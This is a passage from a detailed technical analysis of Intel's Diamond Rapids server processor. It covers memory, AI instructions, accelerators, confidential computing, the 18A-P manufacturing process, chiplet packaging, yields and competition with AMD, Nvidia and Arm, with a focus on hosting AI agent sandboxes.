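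In a GPU server, eight GPUs with 16 lanes each take up all 128 lanes of a single Diamond Rapids, which leaves no fast lanes for the network unless the server maker adds a switch chip. A second processor solves this if it uses few UPI links. In a server that only runs sandboxes, the second processor's main benefit, shared memory, helps little because the sandboxes share hardly any data. Two single-processor servers would do the same work and keep all 256 lanes.

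### Two ways to use CXL memory

Compute Express Link (CXL) runs over the same wires as PCIe. It lets a core read memory on an attached card with the same instructions it uses for main memory, while the hardware keeps the caches consistent. Such a read typically takes around twice as long as one from a local module. At PCIe 6.0 speed, 16 lanes add as much as 128 GB a second in each direction, compared with 102 GB a second for reads and writes combined on one MRDIMM channel.

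Sistla lists two memory modes, one-level (1LM) and flat two-level (Flat2LM), without describing them in detail, but both terms have an established meaning at Intel. On a server with 1 TB of ordinary memory and 1 TB of slower CXL memory, 1LM presents the two as separate regions, and the operating system or the program decides where to put data. Flat2LM presents them as a single 2 TB region. When a core needs data from the slow half, the hardware swaps it with data in the fast half. The mode is called "flat" because both halves count towards the capacity. In Intel's older two-level design, the fast memory served as a cache for the slow memory and added nothing to the total.

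An agent's sandbox may sit idle for ten seconds or more while a model writes its next command, which gives the operating system an unusually good opportunity to move the sandbox's data. In one-level mode, software could move the data to CXL memory when the wait begins and bring it back just before the command arrives. Flat mode needs no such software, but the hardware starts moving data back only when a core requests it, so the first moments after each wait would be slower. CXL cards also need memory chips, so using them doesn't avoid the shortage.

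### AMX: multiplying small matrices in one step

AMX speeds up the arithmetic that language models depend on. Consider two matrices with two rows and two columns each:

| A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

The 19 in the upper left corner is 1×5 + 2×7, and the other three results follow the same pattern, so the product takes eight multiplications. A core without special hardware does them one at a time or in short rows. With AMX, the core loads A and B into tiles, which are registers that each hold a small matrix. A single instruction then does all the multiplications and adds the results to a third tile.

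A full tile has 16 rows of 64 bytes. With 8-bit numbers, one instruction can multiply a 16 × 64 matrix by a 64 × 16 matrix, which requires 16 × 16 × 64, or 16,384, multiplications. This instruction takes several clock cycles, but a conventional vector instruction performs only 64 multiplications. A language model's matrices are far larger than a tile, so the software cuts them into blocks and accumulates the partial sums in the third tile.

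AMX in the current generation handles FP16, BF16 (another 16-bit format) and INT8, according to Intel's workstation slides. Diamond Rapids adds FP8, an eight-bit format that halves the size of 16-bit weights but saves no space compared with INT8. FP8 suits models whose weights are mostly small with a few large exceptions, because its values are close together near zero and far apart at larger sizes, whereas INT8's are evenly spaced. Operators also do not need to convert the many models that developers publish in FP8 before running them.

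In theory, a Diamond Rapids processor can generate text about as fast as Crescent Island, Intel's new GPU. Running Llama 3.3 70B at one byte per weight requires reading 70 GB from memory for each token. Diamond Rapids' memory bandwidth of 1,638 GB a second allows at most 23 tokens a second, and Crescent Island's 1,500 GB a second allows 21. With ordinary DDR5 modules, the processor's limit drops to about 15.

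Reading long inputs and serving many users at once depend on arithmetic speed instead. No comparison is possible for these tasks yet, because AMX's total throughput depends on the clock speed and core details that Rißka found missing.

A more practical objection to running a large model this way on an agent server is that cores multiplying matrices can't run tests at the same time, and a model using the full memory bandwidth leaves none for the sandboxes. A small model is easier to fit in. One with 8 billion weights in FP8 needs 240 GB a second to write 30 tokens a second, about 15% of the peak bandwidth. Such a model could check an agent's commands for danger or pick out relevant documents. In Intel's article on MRDIMMs, its product manager Bhanu Jaiswal likewise recommended Xeon for small language models, recommendation systems and traditional deep learning. GPUs are better suited to long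 inputs to large models and to heavy traffic from many users.

In August, Intel promised that the enhanced AMX would accelerate "next-generation AI applications" but gave no benchmark. eWeek points out that independent tests of the processor are still to come.

### AVX 10.2 and APX

A vector instruction applies the same operation to a row of numbers. A 512-bit register holds 16 numbers of 32 bits or 64 of 8 bits, so one addition instruction can produce 16 or 64 sums. AVX10.2 is the newest version of Intel's vector instructions. Its predecessor, AVX-512, came in many optional parts that programs had to check for separately, and AVX10 replaces them with numbered versions. Version 10.2 adds support for the small number formats used in AI, which helps with the steps between matrix multiplications, such as scaling and converting results.

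Vector instructions are also useful for processing text. Agents usually exchange tool calls in JSON, a format full of brackets and quotation marks, and a vector instruction can check 64 characters at once for a quotation mark. Current Xeons can already do this with AVX-512, so the new version probably changes little for that part of an agent's work.

APX, or Advanced Performance Extensions, is for ordinary code. Its main change is to raise the number of general-purpose registers to 32, from the 16 that Intel's server processors have had for two decades. These registers are small storage slots inside a core that hold the integers and addresses a program is working on. Code that needs 20 values at once can keep them all in 32 registers, but with 16 it has to keep at least four in memory and use extra instructions to store and reload them.

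APX also lets an instruction write its result to a third register. A conventional x86 addition overwrites one of its two inputs, so a program that still needs that input has to copy it first. Other new instructions take effect only if a given condition holds. They can replace some branches, which slow the core down when it predicts them incorrectly.

The compiler decides which registers a program uses, so existing programs run as before and don't benefit from the new registers until developers recompile them. Sistla says the source code needs no changes. A program that uses the new registers doesn't run on older processors, so anyone who distributes software for both has to provide two versions or one that contains both kinds of code.

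Agent servers are fairly well placed for this because the sandbox often compiles the agent's project before a test run anyway, and a compiler option could be enough to use APX. But the compiler, the Python interpreter and the system libraries usually come already compiled, so the operator would have to rebuild them or wait for someone else to. Since most of what runs in a sandbox is ordinary integer code, APX could do more for agents than AMX, even though it is not an AI feature. Sistla promises a performance increase for recompiled software but doesn't say how large.

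### Accelerators for copying, compressing and encrypting

Each Fabric Hub has two groups of accelerators, circuits that do a narrow range of jobs and leave the cores free for other work. Each group has three types of accelerator. The Data Streaming Accelerator (DSA) copies, fills and compares blocks of memory. The In-Memory Analytics Accelerator (IAA) compresses and decompresses data and filters it for database queries. QuickAssist Technology (QAT) handles encryption and compression, mostly for network traffic and storage.

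When a server starts a sandbox, QAT could decrypt the sandbox's files if they arrive over an encrypted connection, IAA could unpack them, and DSA could copy them into memory. IAA could also compress the memory of sandboxes that are waiting for the model, which would ease the capacity problem.

How much time this saves depends on the length of the tool step. If the CPU spends 1.5 seconds of a 30-second test run on copying, unpacking and encryption, accelerators that did this work instantly would shorten the run by 5%. If the agent only reads one file and starting the sandbox takes most of the time, the saving could be much larger. Programs have to send work to the accelerators explicitly, but a cloud operator can build that into the software that manages the sandboxes, so the programs inside need no changes. Xeons have had all three types of accelerator since 2023, and Sistla gives no speeds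 for the new versions.

### Protected virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and many operators use one for each sandbox. Normally the software that manages the virtual machines can read all of their memory. With Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine and blocks other software on the server, including the management software, from reading it. On Diamond Rapids, encryption engines in the hubs cover both ordinary and CXL memory. The TDX Connect extension brings attached devices such as GPUs into the protected area, so the virtual machine can exchange data with them directly. The processor also supports the older SGX, which protects part of a single program. The basic protection isn't new, as Intel already advertised TDX and SGX for Xeon 6+ in June.

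A sandbox protects the server from the agent, while TDX protects the agent's data from the server and whoever runs it. This matters to a company that lets an agent work on confidential source code in a rented data center. TDX slows the work because every handover between the virtual machine and the management software takes extra steps, and test runs that read many small files can cause a lot of handovers. Sistla doesn't say how much speed is lost. TDX also doesn't restrict what the agent does with data it is allowed to read. If an attacker tricks an agent with internet access into sending the source code elsewhere, the encryption won't stop it.

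## How the chips are manufactured: the 18A-P process, stacked dies and copper links

Intel makes all 22 dies of Diamond Rapids in its own factories, so the processor's speed, price and supply depend on how well those factories work. The core dies use 18A-P, an improved version of the 18A process used for Xeon 6+ and Wildcat Lake. The name refers to 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometers, but nothing on the chip has to be that small. Intel (2026) gives the distance between neighboring transistor gates as 50 nanometers.

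### Gate-all-around transistors and backside power

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate determines whether current can flow through a thin piece of silicon called the channel. In the older FinFET design, which the Intel 3 process uses, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its four sides. Some current leaks past the gate even when the transistor is off, and the leakage gets worse as transistors shrink. In 18A, the channel consists of thin horizontal ribbons, each surrounded by the gate, so the transistor shuts off current more reliably and works at lower voltages. Intel calls this gate-all-around design RibbonFET. Intel stacks four ribbons in each transistor, while Samsung and TSMC use three, according to Futurum Group's *Will Intel 18A-P Risk Production Bring External Foundry Customers Through the Door?* (2026). The extra ribbon lets the transistor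 carry more current.

The other change is to how power reaches the transistors. A conventional chip has all its wiring on one side, so power and signals share many layers of fine wiring. This wiring has resistance, so the voltage briefly drops when many transistors switch at once, and the chip needs a higher supply voltage or a slower clock as a safety margin. 18A moves the main power wires to the back of the wafer, where they can be thicker and more direct. Intel calls this PowerVia.

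The largest momentary voltage drop is under 10 millivolts on 18A, compared with more than 90 on Intel 3, according to *VLSI 2026* (2026), Intel's article for Semiconductor Engineering. A 90-millivolt drop is 12% of a 0.75-volt supply. The signal wires also have more room, which shrinks blocks of circuitry by about 11%. Intel estimates that the steadier voltage allows a 5 to 6% higher clock frequency or up to 15% less power, though its press release from the same conference gives "greater than 15%".

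In Intel's tests of CPU cores, the new transistors and power supply together raised the frequency at 0.5 volts by about 30% over FinFET. Low voltages matter for a 256-core processor because the cores share one power budget and can't all run at high voltage.

Backside power makes cooling harder. In a conventional chip, a thick layer of silicon behind the transistors spreads heat sideways. Manufacturers must remove most of that layer to make room for the power wires, so hot spots form more easily.

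### What 18A-P adds

Transistors differ in their threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which they turn on. Those with a lower threshold switch faster but leak more current. Designers usually have four grades, and 18A-P adds a fifth between the two fastest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production* (2026). If one path through a core is slightly too slow with the second-fastest grade, a designer using 18A would need the fastest and leakiest grade there, but on 18A-P the new grade may be enough.

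Intel has also reduced variation between transistors. Some chips come out of the factory with slower transistors than others, so designers check each design at "skew corners", the extreme combinations of slow and fast transistors they have to expect. According to Sistla's slides, these corners are now 33% tighter. For example, if the slowest acceptable chip used to be 9% slower than a typical one, it would now be 6% slower, and Intel could promise a higher clock speed for the same design.

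A new transistor option called Power Boost adds a direct contact on the back of the transistor to the usual one on the front, which gives the current two paths and lowers the contact resistance. Intel lists a frequency gain of over 10% for these transistors. Tom's Hardware points out that the standard ones gain much less. The benefit for Diamond Rapids therefore depends on how widely its cores use Power Boost.

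Sistla also presents a 20 to 40% reduction in thermal resistance and a 10 to 30% reduction in the electrical resistance of vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring. Intel's June press release confirms which range applies to which. Lower thermal resistance partly offsets the cooling problem. A hot spot that was 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings would instead be 12 to 16 degrees warmer. Lower via resistance lets signals travel faster between layers.

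### Why 9% on a test block isn't 9% on a server

Intel says these changes together give 9% more performance than 18A at the same power, or 18% less power at the same performance. The power saving is larger because a chip that doesn't need the extra speed can run at a lower voltage, and power rises roughly with the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage from 0.75 to 0.68 volts would by itself save about 18%.

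Futurum Group, which counts Intel as a past or present client, considers this improvement unusually large for a revision of an existing process. It cites Intel's statement that a new process typically brings 10 to 15%.

Intel obtained the figures at 0.75 volts on a sub-block of a standard core from Arm, whose core designs many chipmakers use. Such a block is convenient for comparing processes because its design stays the same, but it is only part of a core that Intel did not design.

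A processor also spends time waiting for data. If a program computes for 60% of its running time and waits for memory for the other 40%, a core that is 9% faster shortens the run by only 5%. The power saving is also smaller for the whole processor, because it applies only to the core dies. If they use 70% of the processor's power, an 18% saving there reduces the total by about 13%.

The cores of the current Granite Rapids use Intel 3, so a buyer who replaces a Granite Rapids server would benefit from both the step to 18A and the smaller step to 18A-P. The new core design should also help.

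### Three processes in one package

Only the 16 core dies use 18A-P. The four base dies use Intel 3-T and the two hubs use Intel 3, as Tom's Hardware reported from Hot Chips. Sistla doesn't explain the division, but it follows a common pattern. Cores are mostly logic, which gains the most from faster transistors. Cache memory cells shrink much less from one process to the next, and the circuits that drive signals off the chip hardly shrink. A newer process would therefore make the base dies and hubs more expensive without making them much better.

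Unlike the hubs, the base dies also need through-silicon vias, which are vertical copper connections that run through the whole die. The base dies lie between the package and the cores, so power and signals for the cores have to pass through them. The T in Intel 3-T stands for these vias.

Limited supply is another reason to save the newest process for the cores. Tan and Zinsner, Intel's chief executive and chief financial officer, said in July that demand for Intel's products exceeded what its factories could make. Their *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) also lists wafers and package substrates as scarce across the industry. Making base dies on Intel 3-T leaves more 18A-family wafers for cores, although Intel 3 capacity is also limited.

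### How smaller dies raise yield

A factory makes many dies on each wafer, and yield is the share of them that work. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. For illustration, take a density of 0.2 and assume that 256 cores need 8 square centimeters of silicon. Intel has published neither figure.

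| | One large die | 16 small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 8 cm² | 0.5 cm² |
| Yield | e^(−1.6) = 20% | e^(−0.1) = 90% |
| Silicon needed for one working set of 256 cores | 8 ÷ 0.202 = 40 cm² | 8 ÷ 0.905 = 8.8 cm² |

With small dies, a defect ruins half a square centimeter of silicon instead of eight, so making the same number of working cores takes less than a quarter of the silicon.

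The example exaggerates the benefit, because chipmakers usually switch off a single bad core in a large die and sell the rest. If Intel could sell the large die with up to two defects, each in a different core, 78% of the dies would be usable and each one sold would take about 10 square centimeters of silicon. The small dies would still use slightly less.

The small dies also lose their advantage if Intel can't test them before assembly. The chance that 16 untested dies all work is 0.905 to the 16th power, or 20%, the same as for the large die. Assembly can also fail. If placing each of the 22 dies succeeds 99.5% of the time, about one package in ten fails, and many working dies may be lost with it.

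### Hybrid bonding, bridges and copper

Intel attaches the core dies to the base dies with Foveros Direct 3D, its form of hybrid bonding. Each die has a very flat insulating surface with small copper pads in it. When Intel presses two of these surfaces together, the insulators stick, and heat then makes the copper expand until the facing pads fuse. Older stacking methods put a bump of solder between each pair of facing pads, which limits how close neighboring pads can be.

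Signals travel between the base dies and the hubs through copper wires in the package substrate, the small circuit board under the dies. These links follow UCIe-S, the version of the open UCIe standard for ordinary substrates, and each data wire carries 16 gigabits a second, according to Sistla.

Xeon 6+ also has stacked dies but connects its stacks with EMIB, as an Intel slide in StorageReview's *Intel Hot Chips 2026* (2026) shows. EMIB is a small silicon bridge embedded in the substrate where two dies meet. Wires on silicon can be much finer than wires in a substrate. Intel (2026) promotes the bridges as cheaper than an interposer, which is a large sheet of silicon under all the dies.

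| Connection | Distance between contacts | Contacts per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid bonding | under 5 micrometers | over 40,000 |
| EMIB | 45 micrometers | about 490 |
| UCIe-S | 100 micrometers or more | at most 100 |

The hybrid-bonding figure comes from Intel and applies to base dies made on another process, 18A-PT, so the pads in Diamond Rapids may be further apart. The EMIB figure is from TechPowerUp, and the last figure is from the UCIe standard. The table helps explain why Intel puts the shared cache directly under the cores. They use it constantly, and only stacking provides enough connections for that traffic.

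The links to the hubs carry less data. Reading from memory at the full 1,638 GB a second takes about 820 data wires running at 16 gigabits a second each, or about 205 per base die. Each base die also needs wires for writes, devices and traffic from the other blocks. A substrate can hold that many wires, but they take up more of the die's edge than EMIB would.

The difference in energy is modest. TechPowerUp gives about 0.25 picojoules per bit for EMIB, and the UCIe standard's target for ordinary substrates (UCIe-S) is about twice that. At full memory speed, EMIB would use 3.3 watts and UCIe-S 6.6. Full traffic from the 128 device lanes would raise the totals to about 7 and 15 watts, but the whole processor will probably use several hundred.

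A signal crosses 30 millimeters of substrate in roughly 0.2 nanoseconds. Most of the latency comes from the circuits at each end, which align the data with the receiving die's clock and check it for errors. The slow traffic between blocks that concerns Wong and Patel therefore depends mainly on the number of crossings and the design of these circuits.

In return, the links can reach farther and the package is simpler. Copper wires can run across the package, whereas an EMIB bridge joins adjacent dies, so copper makes it easier to connect every base die to both hubs. Intel also doesn't have to make the bridges or embed them precisely in the substrate.

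Cost and reach are more convincing reasons for the copper links than the one Intel gave in August, when it presented them as early adoption of UCIe, an open standard for joining dies. A shared standard could eventually let a customer put another company's die next to Intel's, but Intel Foundry, the company's manufacturing arm, makes and packages all of Diamond Rapids, according to TrendForce's *Intel Unveils Three AI Architectures at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). UCIe also runs over silicon bridges, so it doesn't require copper wires in the substrate. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs* covers EMIB-T, a new type of bridge meant to increase UCIe bandwidth.

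An Intel test chip suggests that copper links could match the performance of bridges. It sent 48 gigabits a second per wire across up to 30 millimeters of ordinary substrate, according to gentic.news' *Intel's UCIe-S Hits 48 Gb/s on 22nm, Beats 3nm EMIB*. That was three times the data rate of the EMIB design in the comparison and 2.8 times its bandwidth density. However, Diamond Rapids' links run at a third of the test chip's speed. With the same wire spacing, their bandwidth density would be slightly below that of the EMIB design, so the test is weak evidence about this processor.

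Intel is keeping EMIB. Tan said in July that the backlog of orders for EMIB-T was growing and that customers' products would go into volume production in 2027. In November, Microsoft became the first company to announce that it would use EMIB in its own chips for its Azure cloud (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Using copper links in Diamond Rapids may leave more EMIB capacity for such customers, though Intel hasn't given this as a reason.

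### Yield and volume by December 2026

Intel's 18A factories improved during 2026, but the published yield figures are hard to reconcile. In May, Tan said that yields were rising by 7 to 8% a month (TrendForce, *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected*, 2026). After Intel's second-quarter results, the KeyBanc analyst John Vinh wrote in a note that the yield was 85%, up from 65% a quarter earlier (quoted in Lapedus, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, 2026). Yet on 18 November Tan gave a figure of only 70%, without saying what it measured.

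The two men may have meant different chips, since yield probably didn't fall by 15 points while Intel was increasing production and cutting costs. By the formula above, if a small die has a yield of 85%, a die 2.2 times as large has a yield of 70% at the same defect density. It is therefore hard to judge the factory from a yield figure without knowing the die size, and neither man's figure can be applied to Diamond Rapids' core dies.

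The evidence on volume and cost is more consistent. Tan and Zinsner reported that 18A output grew by more than 50% in the second quarter and was about 25% above target. They also said the cost of the main version of Panther Lake, Intel's more expensive laptop chip, had fallen by roughly half since the start of the year. In early July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Intel had fixed a problem with yields varying between wafers and was producing up to 15,000 wafers a month.

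18A-P entered risk production in June, which means Intel is making small numbers of wafers on the normal production line to find problems before full production. Tom's Hardware says this stage usually begins 12 to 24 months before mass production, but expects a shorter wait for a revision of an existing process. A wait of 12 to 18 months would fit a Diamond Rapids launch in the second half of 2027. Futurum Group lists a one-quarter gap in defect density between 18A-P and 18A among the things to watch. Intel has not published yield figures for 18A-P.

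### Customers outside Intel

An outside customer is a more independent test of 18A-P than Intel's own products because it can choose another factory. Tan announced in November that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A, and Ranade then specified that the customer would use 18A-P. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name or the size of the order. 박 (2026) points out in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that the contract is separate from Microsoft's EMIB agreement.

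It is also unclear in what sense this customer is the first. According to Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and Intel didn't explain how the new deal differs. Reports have also linked Apple to the process, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed them.

Outside customers accounted for only $293 million, or 5%, of Intel Foundry's $5.8 billion in second-quarter revenue, even with packaging and testing included. Nearly all the rest came from Intel's own product divisions. The unit lost $2.1 billion that quarter. In the third quarter it lost $1.9 billion (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026), though its revenue was 58% higher than a year earlier (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026).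 Lapedus puts its total losses since the start of 2024 at $28 billion. More outside orders would help Intel spread the cost of its factories over more wafers, but chips for those customers would also compete with Diamond Rapids for 18A-P capacity.

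## Diamond Rapids: changes of plan and competitors

Kundu (2025), in *Intel Diamond Rapids server CPU with up to 192 cores*, described an early leak, a slide that a pseudonymous account had posted on X in July 2025. Kundu expected Diamond Rapids to launch in 2026 with up to 192 cores. By December 2026, the launch had moved to 2027 and the top model had 256 cores. AMD had already launched a 256-core server processor by then.

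### From 192 cores in 2026 to 256 in 2027

The leaked slide showed the 192 cores split evenly among four dies, with a 500-watt power limit for a single-processor server. It listed 8 to 16 memory channels and the 18A process, not 18A-P. Parts of Kundu's article proved accurate, including the second-generation MRDIMMs and the memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. But the early reports gave different core counts. A Wccftech article published before Panther Lake's launch listed up to 256 P-cores for the second half of 2026.

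On 22 January 2026, in their remarks on the previous quarter's results, Tan and Zinsner said that Intel had simplified its server plans and was "focusing resources on the 16-channel Diamond Rapids". They didn't name the version Intel had dropped. It had eight memory channels, according to Mujtaba's *Intel Intros Diamond Rapids “Xeon 7” CPUs Built On 18A-P*, and eWeek reports the same, citing The Register.

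An eight-channel version of Diamond Rapids would have suited cheaper servers. It could use a simpler circuit board and would need only eight memory modules to reach its full bandwidth, which matters when memory costs several times what it did a year ago. Buyers can leave half of the 16 channels empty, but then they pay for a large processor and use half its bandwidth. Without the smaller version, Intel has little new to offer these buyers until the next generation. AMD plans to serve them with its Epyc Venice family, which also includes its largest chips. TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026) reports provisional list prices from $700 to $14,904 for 256 cores.

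In early June, Intel confirmed the Xeon 7 name, the 18A-P process, a launch in 2027 and 50% more cores than the current generation. HVG's *Jönnek az Intel gyémántjai, a Xeon 7 Diamond Rapids processzorok* (2026) reported the new launch date on 7 June. Intel gave only a percentage for the core increase, but Mujtaba calculated a total of 192 cores from Granite Rapids' 128, which matches the leak.

Eleven weeks later, Intel presented a 256-core version at Hot Chips. ServeTheHome had the impression that Intel had added it "very recently" to match AMD. Intel hasn't confirmed that, and it can't have designed a new chip in eleven weeks. More likely, the design always had room for 256 cores and Intel decided late to sell the full version. The 192-core version needs only 12 of the 16 cores on each core die, so Intel could use dies with up to four defective cores. The 256-core version needs 16 dies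 with all cores working, so it will probably be scarcer and more expensive.

Intel has promised only that Diamond Rapids will launch in 2027. ServeTheHome estimates the second half of that year. That fits the usual wait after risk production, which 18A-P entered in June.

At the SC26 conference in November, Roach found the processor at two partners' stands, one of which had a running server. According to Schilling (2026), in *SC26*, Intel published further technical details for the conference. The running server is evidence that the silicon works well enough to start an operating system, but it is weaker evidence about the launch date, because Intel and server makers usually test a new platform for many months between the first working samples and the first sales.

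### What a second thread adds

Diamond Rapids has twice as many cores as Granite Rapids but runs the same number of threads. Mujtaba lists 256 threads for the 128-core Granite Rapids, which has simultaneous multithreading (SMT), and confirms that Diamond Rapids lacks it. AMD's Venice has SMT and runs 512 threads on 256 cores.

To see what SMT does, suppose two agents' test runs must share one core. Each needs 6 seconds of calculation and spends another 4 seconds waiting for data from memory. That wait is split into millions of pauses of about a tenth of a microsecond each, far too short for the operating system to switch to the other run.

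| | Both runs finished after | Time for each run |
|---|---|---|
| One core without SMT, one run after the other | 20 s | 10 s |
| One core with SMT, both runs together | about 16 s | about 16 s |
| Two cores without SMT | 10 s | 10 s |

Without SMT, the core is idle for 8 of the 20 seconds. With SMT, it has a separate set of registers for each program and can execute instructions from one while the other waits. The two runs need at least 12 seconds because that is their combined calculation time. They also compete for the core's caches and arithmetic units, so 16 seconds is a plausible total. The core would then do 25% more work per hour, but each run would take 60% longer than it would alone.

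Gains of about that size are common in server software. If 25% is typical, Granite Rapids' 128 cores match 160 cores without SMT. Moving to Diamond Rapids then multiplies throughput by 1.6 rather than 2, before counting any improvement in the cores themselves. Venice's 256 cores match 320 without SMT, so each Diamond Rapids core would have to be 25% faster than an AMD core for the processor to match Venice.

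SMT helps most when there are more busy programs than cores and the programs often wait for memory, as databases, web servers and compilers do. It also helps customers who pay for software by the core, because they get more work out of each license. Cloud companies often rent out processors by the thread, so they have twice as many units to sell on a Venice server as on a Diamond Rapids server, although a customer who rents a whole core gets a better product.

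A second thread adds almost nothing to a program that already keeps the arithmetic units busy, as a scientific simulation or a language model can. The units have little idle time for the second thread to use. Idle sandboxes don't benefit either, because they need no thread.

Security also limits the use of SMT on agent servers. Two threads on one core share its innermost caches, and since 2018 researchers have published several attacks in which one thread extracts secrets from the other. Careful operators therefore don't let two customers share a core. If each customer runs one single-threaded sandbox, half of Venice's threads stay idle and the two processors are equal again. An operator whose customers each run many sandboxes can put two from the same customer on each core and keep most of the gain from SMT.

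### Coral Rapids and the pressure to hurry

Intel plans to restore simultaneous multithreading (SMT) in the following generation, Coral Rapids. Tan announced this in January and said Intel was putting resources into bringing Coral Rapids forward "where we can". The decision suggests that Intel considers the lack of SMT a competitive weakness, at least in servers.

Tan gave no date. Mujtaba expected Coral Rapids in mid-2028, starting with eight-channel platforms, but thought demand for CPUs would likely lead Intel to launch it earlier. Wccftech's older report had put it in 2028 or 2029. Neither Coral Rapids nor Diamond Rapids appears in the prepared remarks for April or July. Tan named higher factory output as a top priority in both.

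The manufacturing process may limit how much time Intel can save. Mujtaba lists 14A, the generation after 18A, for Coral Rapids, but with a question mark. In July, Tan scheduled risk production of Intel's own 14A products for the second half of 2027 and high-volume production for 2028. If Coral Rapids uses 14A, it is unlikely to arrive in large numbers before 2028.

An earlier Coral Rapids would also shorten Diamond Rapids' time as Intel's best product. If Diamond Rapids appears in late 2027 and Coral Rapids in mid-2028, the gap would be less than a year, compared with about three years between Granite Rapids and Diamond Rapids. Large customers who spend months testing each new platform might skip one of them. They would be most likely to skip Diamond Rapids if their software benefits from SMT or they want the smaller eight-channel servers.

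### Against AMD, Nvidia and Arm

Diamond Rapids' closest competitor is AMD's EPYC Venice, because both processors use the x86 instruction set and run the same compiled programs. Nvidia's Vera and the AGI CPU from the British chip designer Arm use the Arm instruction set. Most open-source tools exist for both instruction sets, but an agent that works on a project with x86-only components needs an x86 server or slow emulation.

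| | Diamond Rapids | AMD EPYC Venice | Nvidia Vera | Arm AGI CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores (maximum) | 256 | 256 | 88 | 136 |
| Threads | 256 | 512 | 176 | 136 |
| Process for the cores | Intel 18A-P | TSMC 2 nm | TSMC 3 nm | TSMC 3 nm |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | over 800 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per core | 6.4 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s | about 6 GB/s |
| Power | up to 650 W (unofficial) | – | – | 300 W |
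| Availability | 2027 | launched July 2026, full range in 2027 | announced for second half of 2026 | announced for second half of 2026 |

A dash means there is no confirmed figure. The process names are a poor guide to quality because each manufacturer chooses its own.

Diamond Rapids has nearly the same specifications as AMD's competing processor. AMD (2026) lists up to 256 cores, 16 memory channels, MRDIMMs at up to 12,800 MT/s and PCIe 6.0, all of which match Diamond Rapids. Intel's processor has somewhat more last-level cache, 1,280 MB against 1,024 MB.

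Intel may also have faster individual cores. Mujtaba expected AMD's 256-core version to use Zen 6c, a compact form of AMD's core. Compact cores usually run at lower clock speeds than full-size ones, while Diamond Rapids uses only full-size P-cores. Faster cores could make up for some of its missing threads, but its clock speeds are unknown.

Those speeds will depend heavily on power. The 650-watt figure comes from early details of the server platform that Mujtaba reported, and Intel hasn't confirmed it. Across 256 cores, it allows 2.5 watts per core, including each core's share of the cache, the hubs and the external connections. A 128-core Granite Rapids at 500 watts has 3.9 watts per core. Diamond Rapids' cores would therefore each have about a third less power when all of them are busy. The two process steps from Intel 3 to 18A-P should make up for much of that, so the clock speed under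 full load may be close to the current generation's.

Nvidia's Vera has about a third as many cores as Diamond Rapids, but more than twice the memory bandwidth per core, and Nvidia sells it mainly to work alongside its own GPUs. Each Vera core can run two threads by dividing its internal resources between them. Arm's chip runs one thread per core, like Diamond Rapids, and its 300-watt limit makes it easier to cool with air. It is the first processor Arm has sold itself, after years of licensing its designs to other companies.

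Vera should do well for the bug-fixing agent if a single test run has to finish quickly, because the expensive GPU may sit idle until it does. A processor with 256 cores is better suited to hundreds of small test runs at once. Many data centers will have both kinds of work.

### Benchmarks, so far without Intel

Sistla's slides contain no benchmark of Diamond Rapids, and their only performance figures are for the 18A-P process. Buyers therefore can't yet compare the processor's performance with that of other processors.

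Both AMD's claims and published tests are available for Venice. AMD launched the family on 23 July, as Mujtaba (2026) reported in *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera*. According to AMD, Venice is 20% faster than Vera on a single core and has 2.2 times the throughput. If AMD used the largest Venice for the comparison, which has 2.9 times as many cores as Vera, each Venice core does about three quarters as much work as a Vera core when all cores are busy. A Venice core can be faster than a Vera core when running alone but slower under full load because all 256 Venice cores share one power budget and one memory system. AMD may also have run the single-core test on a different model with fewer, faster cores.

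AMD also claims up to 3.4 times the performance of Intel's Xeon, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. If the Xeon in that test had 128 cores, Venice's 256 cores account for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 1.7 comes from faster cores, memory or software. Diamond Rapids also doubles the core count, so in that case it would need about 1.7 times the performance per core to catch up. But 3.4 is AMD's most favorable result, and the typical gap is probably much smaller.

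Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* reports a performance gain of up to 93% over AMD's previous generation for a server with two 256-core processors. It also ranks the EPYC 9686F, a model built for high clock speeds, ahead of Vera. If the comparison was with AMD's previous 192-core flagship, part of the 93% comes from having a third more cores, and each core did about 45% more work in the best test, which is a large gain for one generation. Intel has to match that, and it hasn't described the design of the core it will use.

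Amir (2026), in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, reports that AMD won't ship the full Venice range until 2027, which narrows its lead for buyers who want one of the later models.

*AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports, however, that AMD has confirmed two more EPYC processors for 2027. Verano is designed for high clock speeds, and Venice-X has additional cache stacked on the processor. AMD's earlier server chips with stacked cache had three times as much cache as the ordinary versions. An increase close to that would end Intel's lead in cache size in the same year that Diamond Rapids goes on sale.

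### A market short of processors

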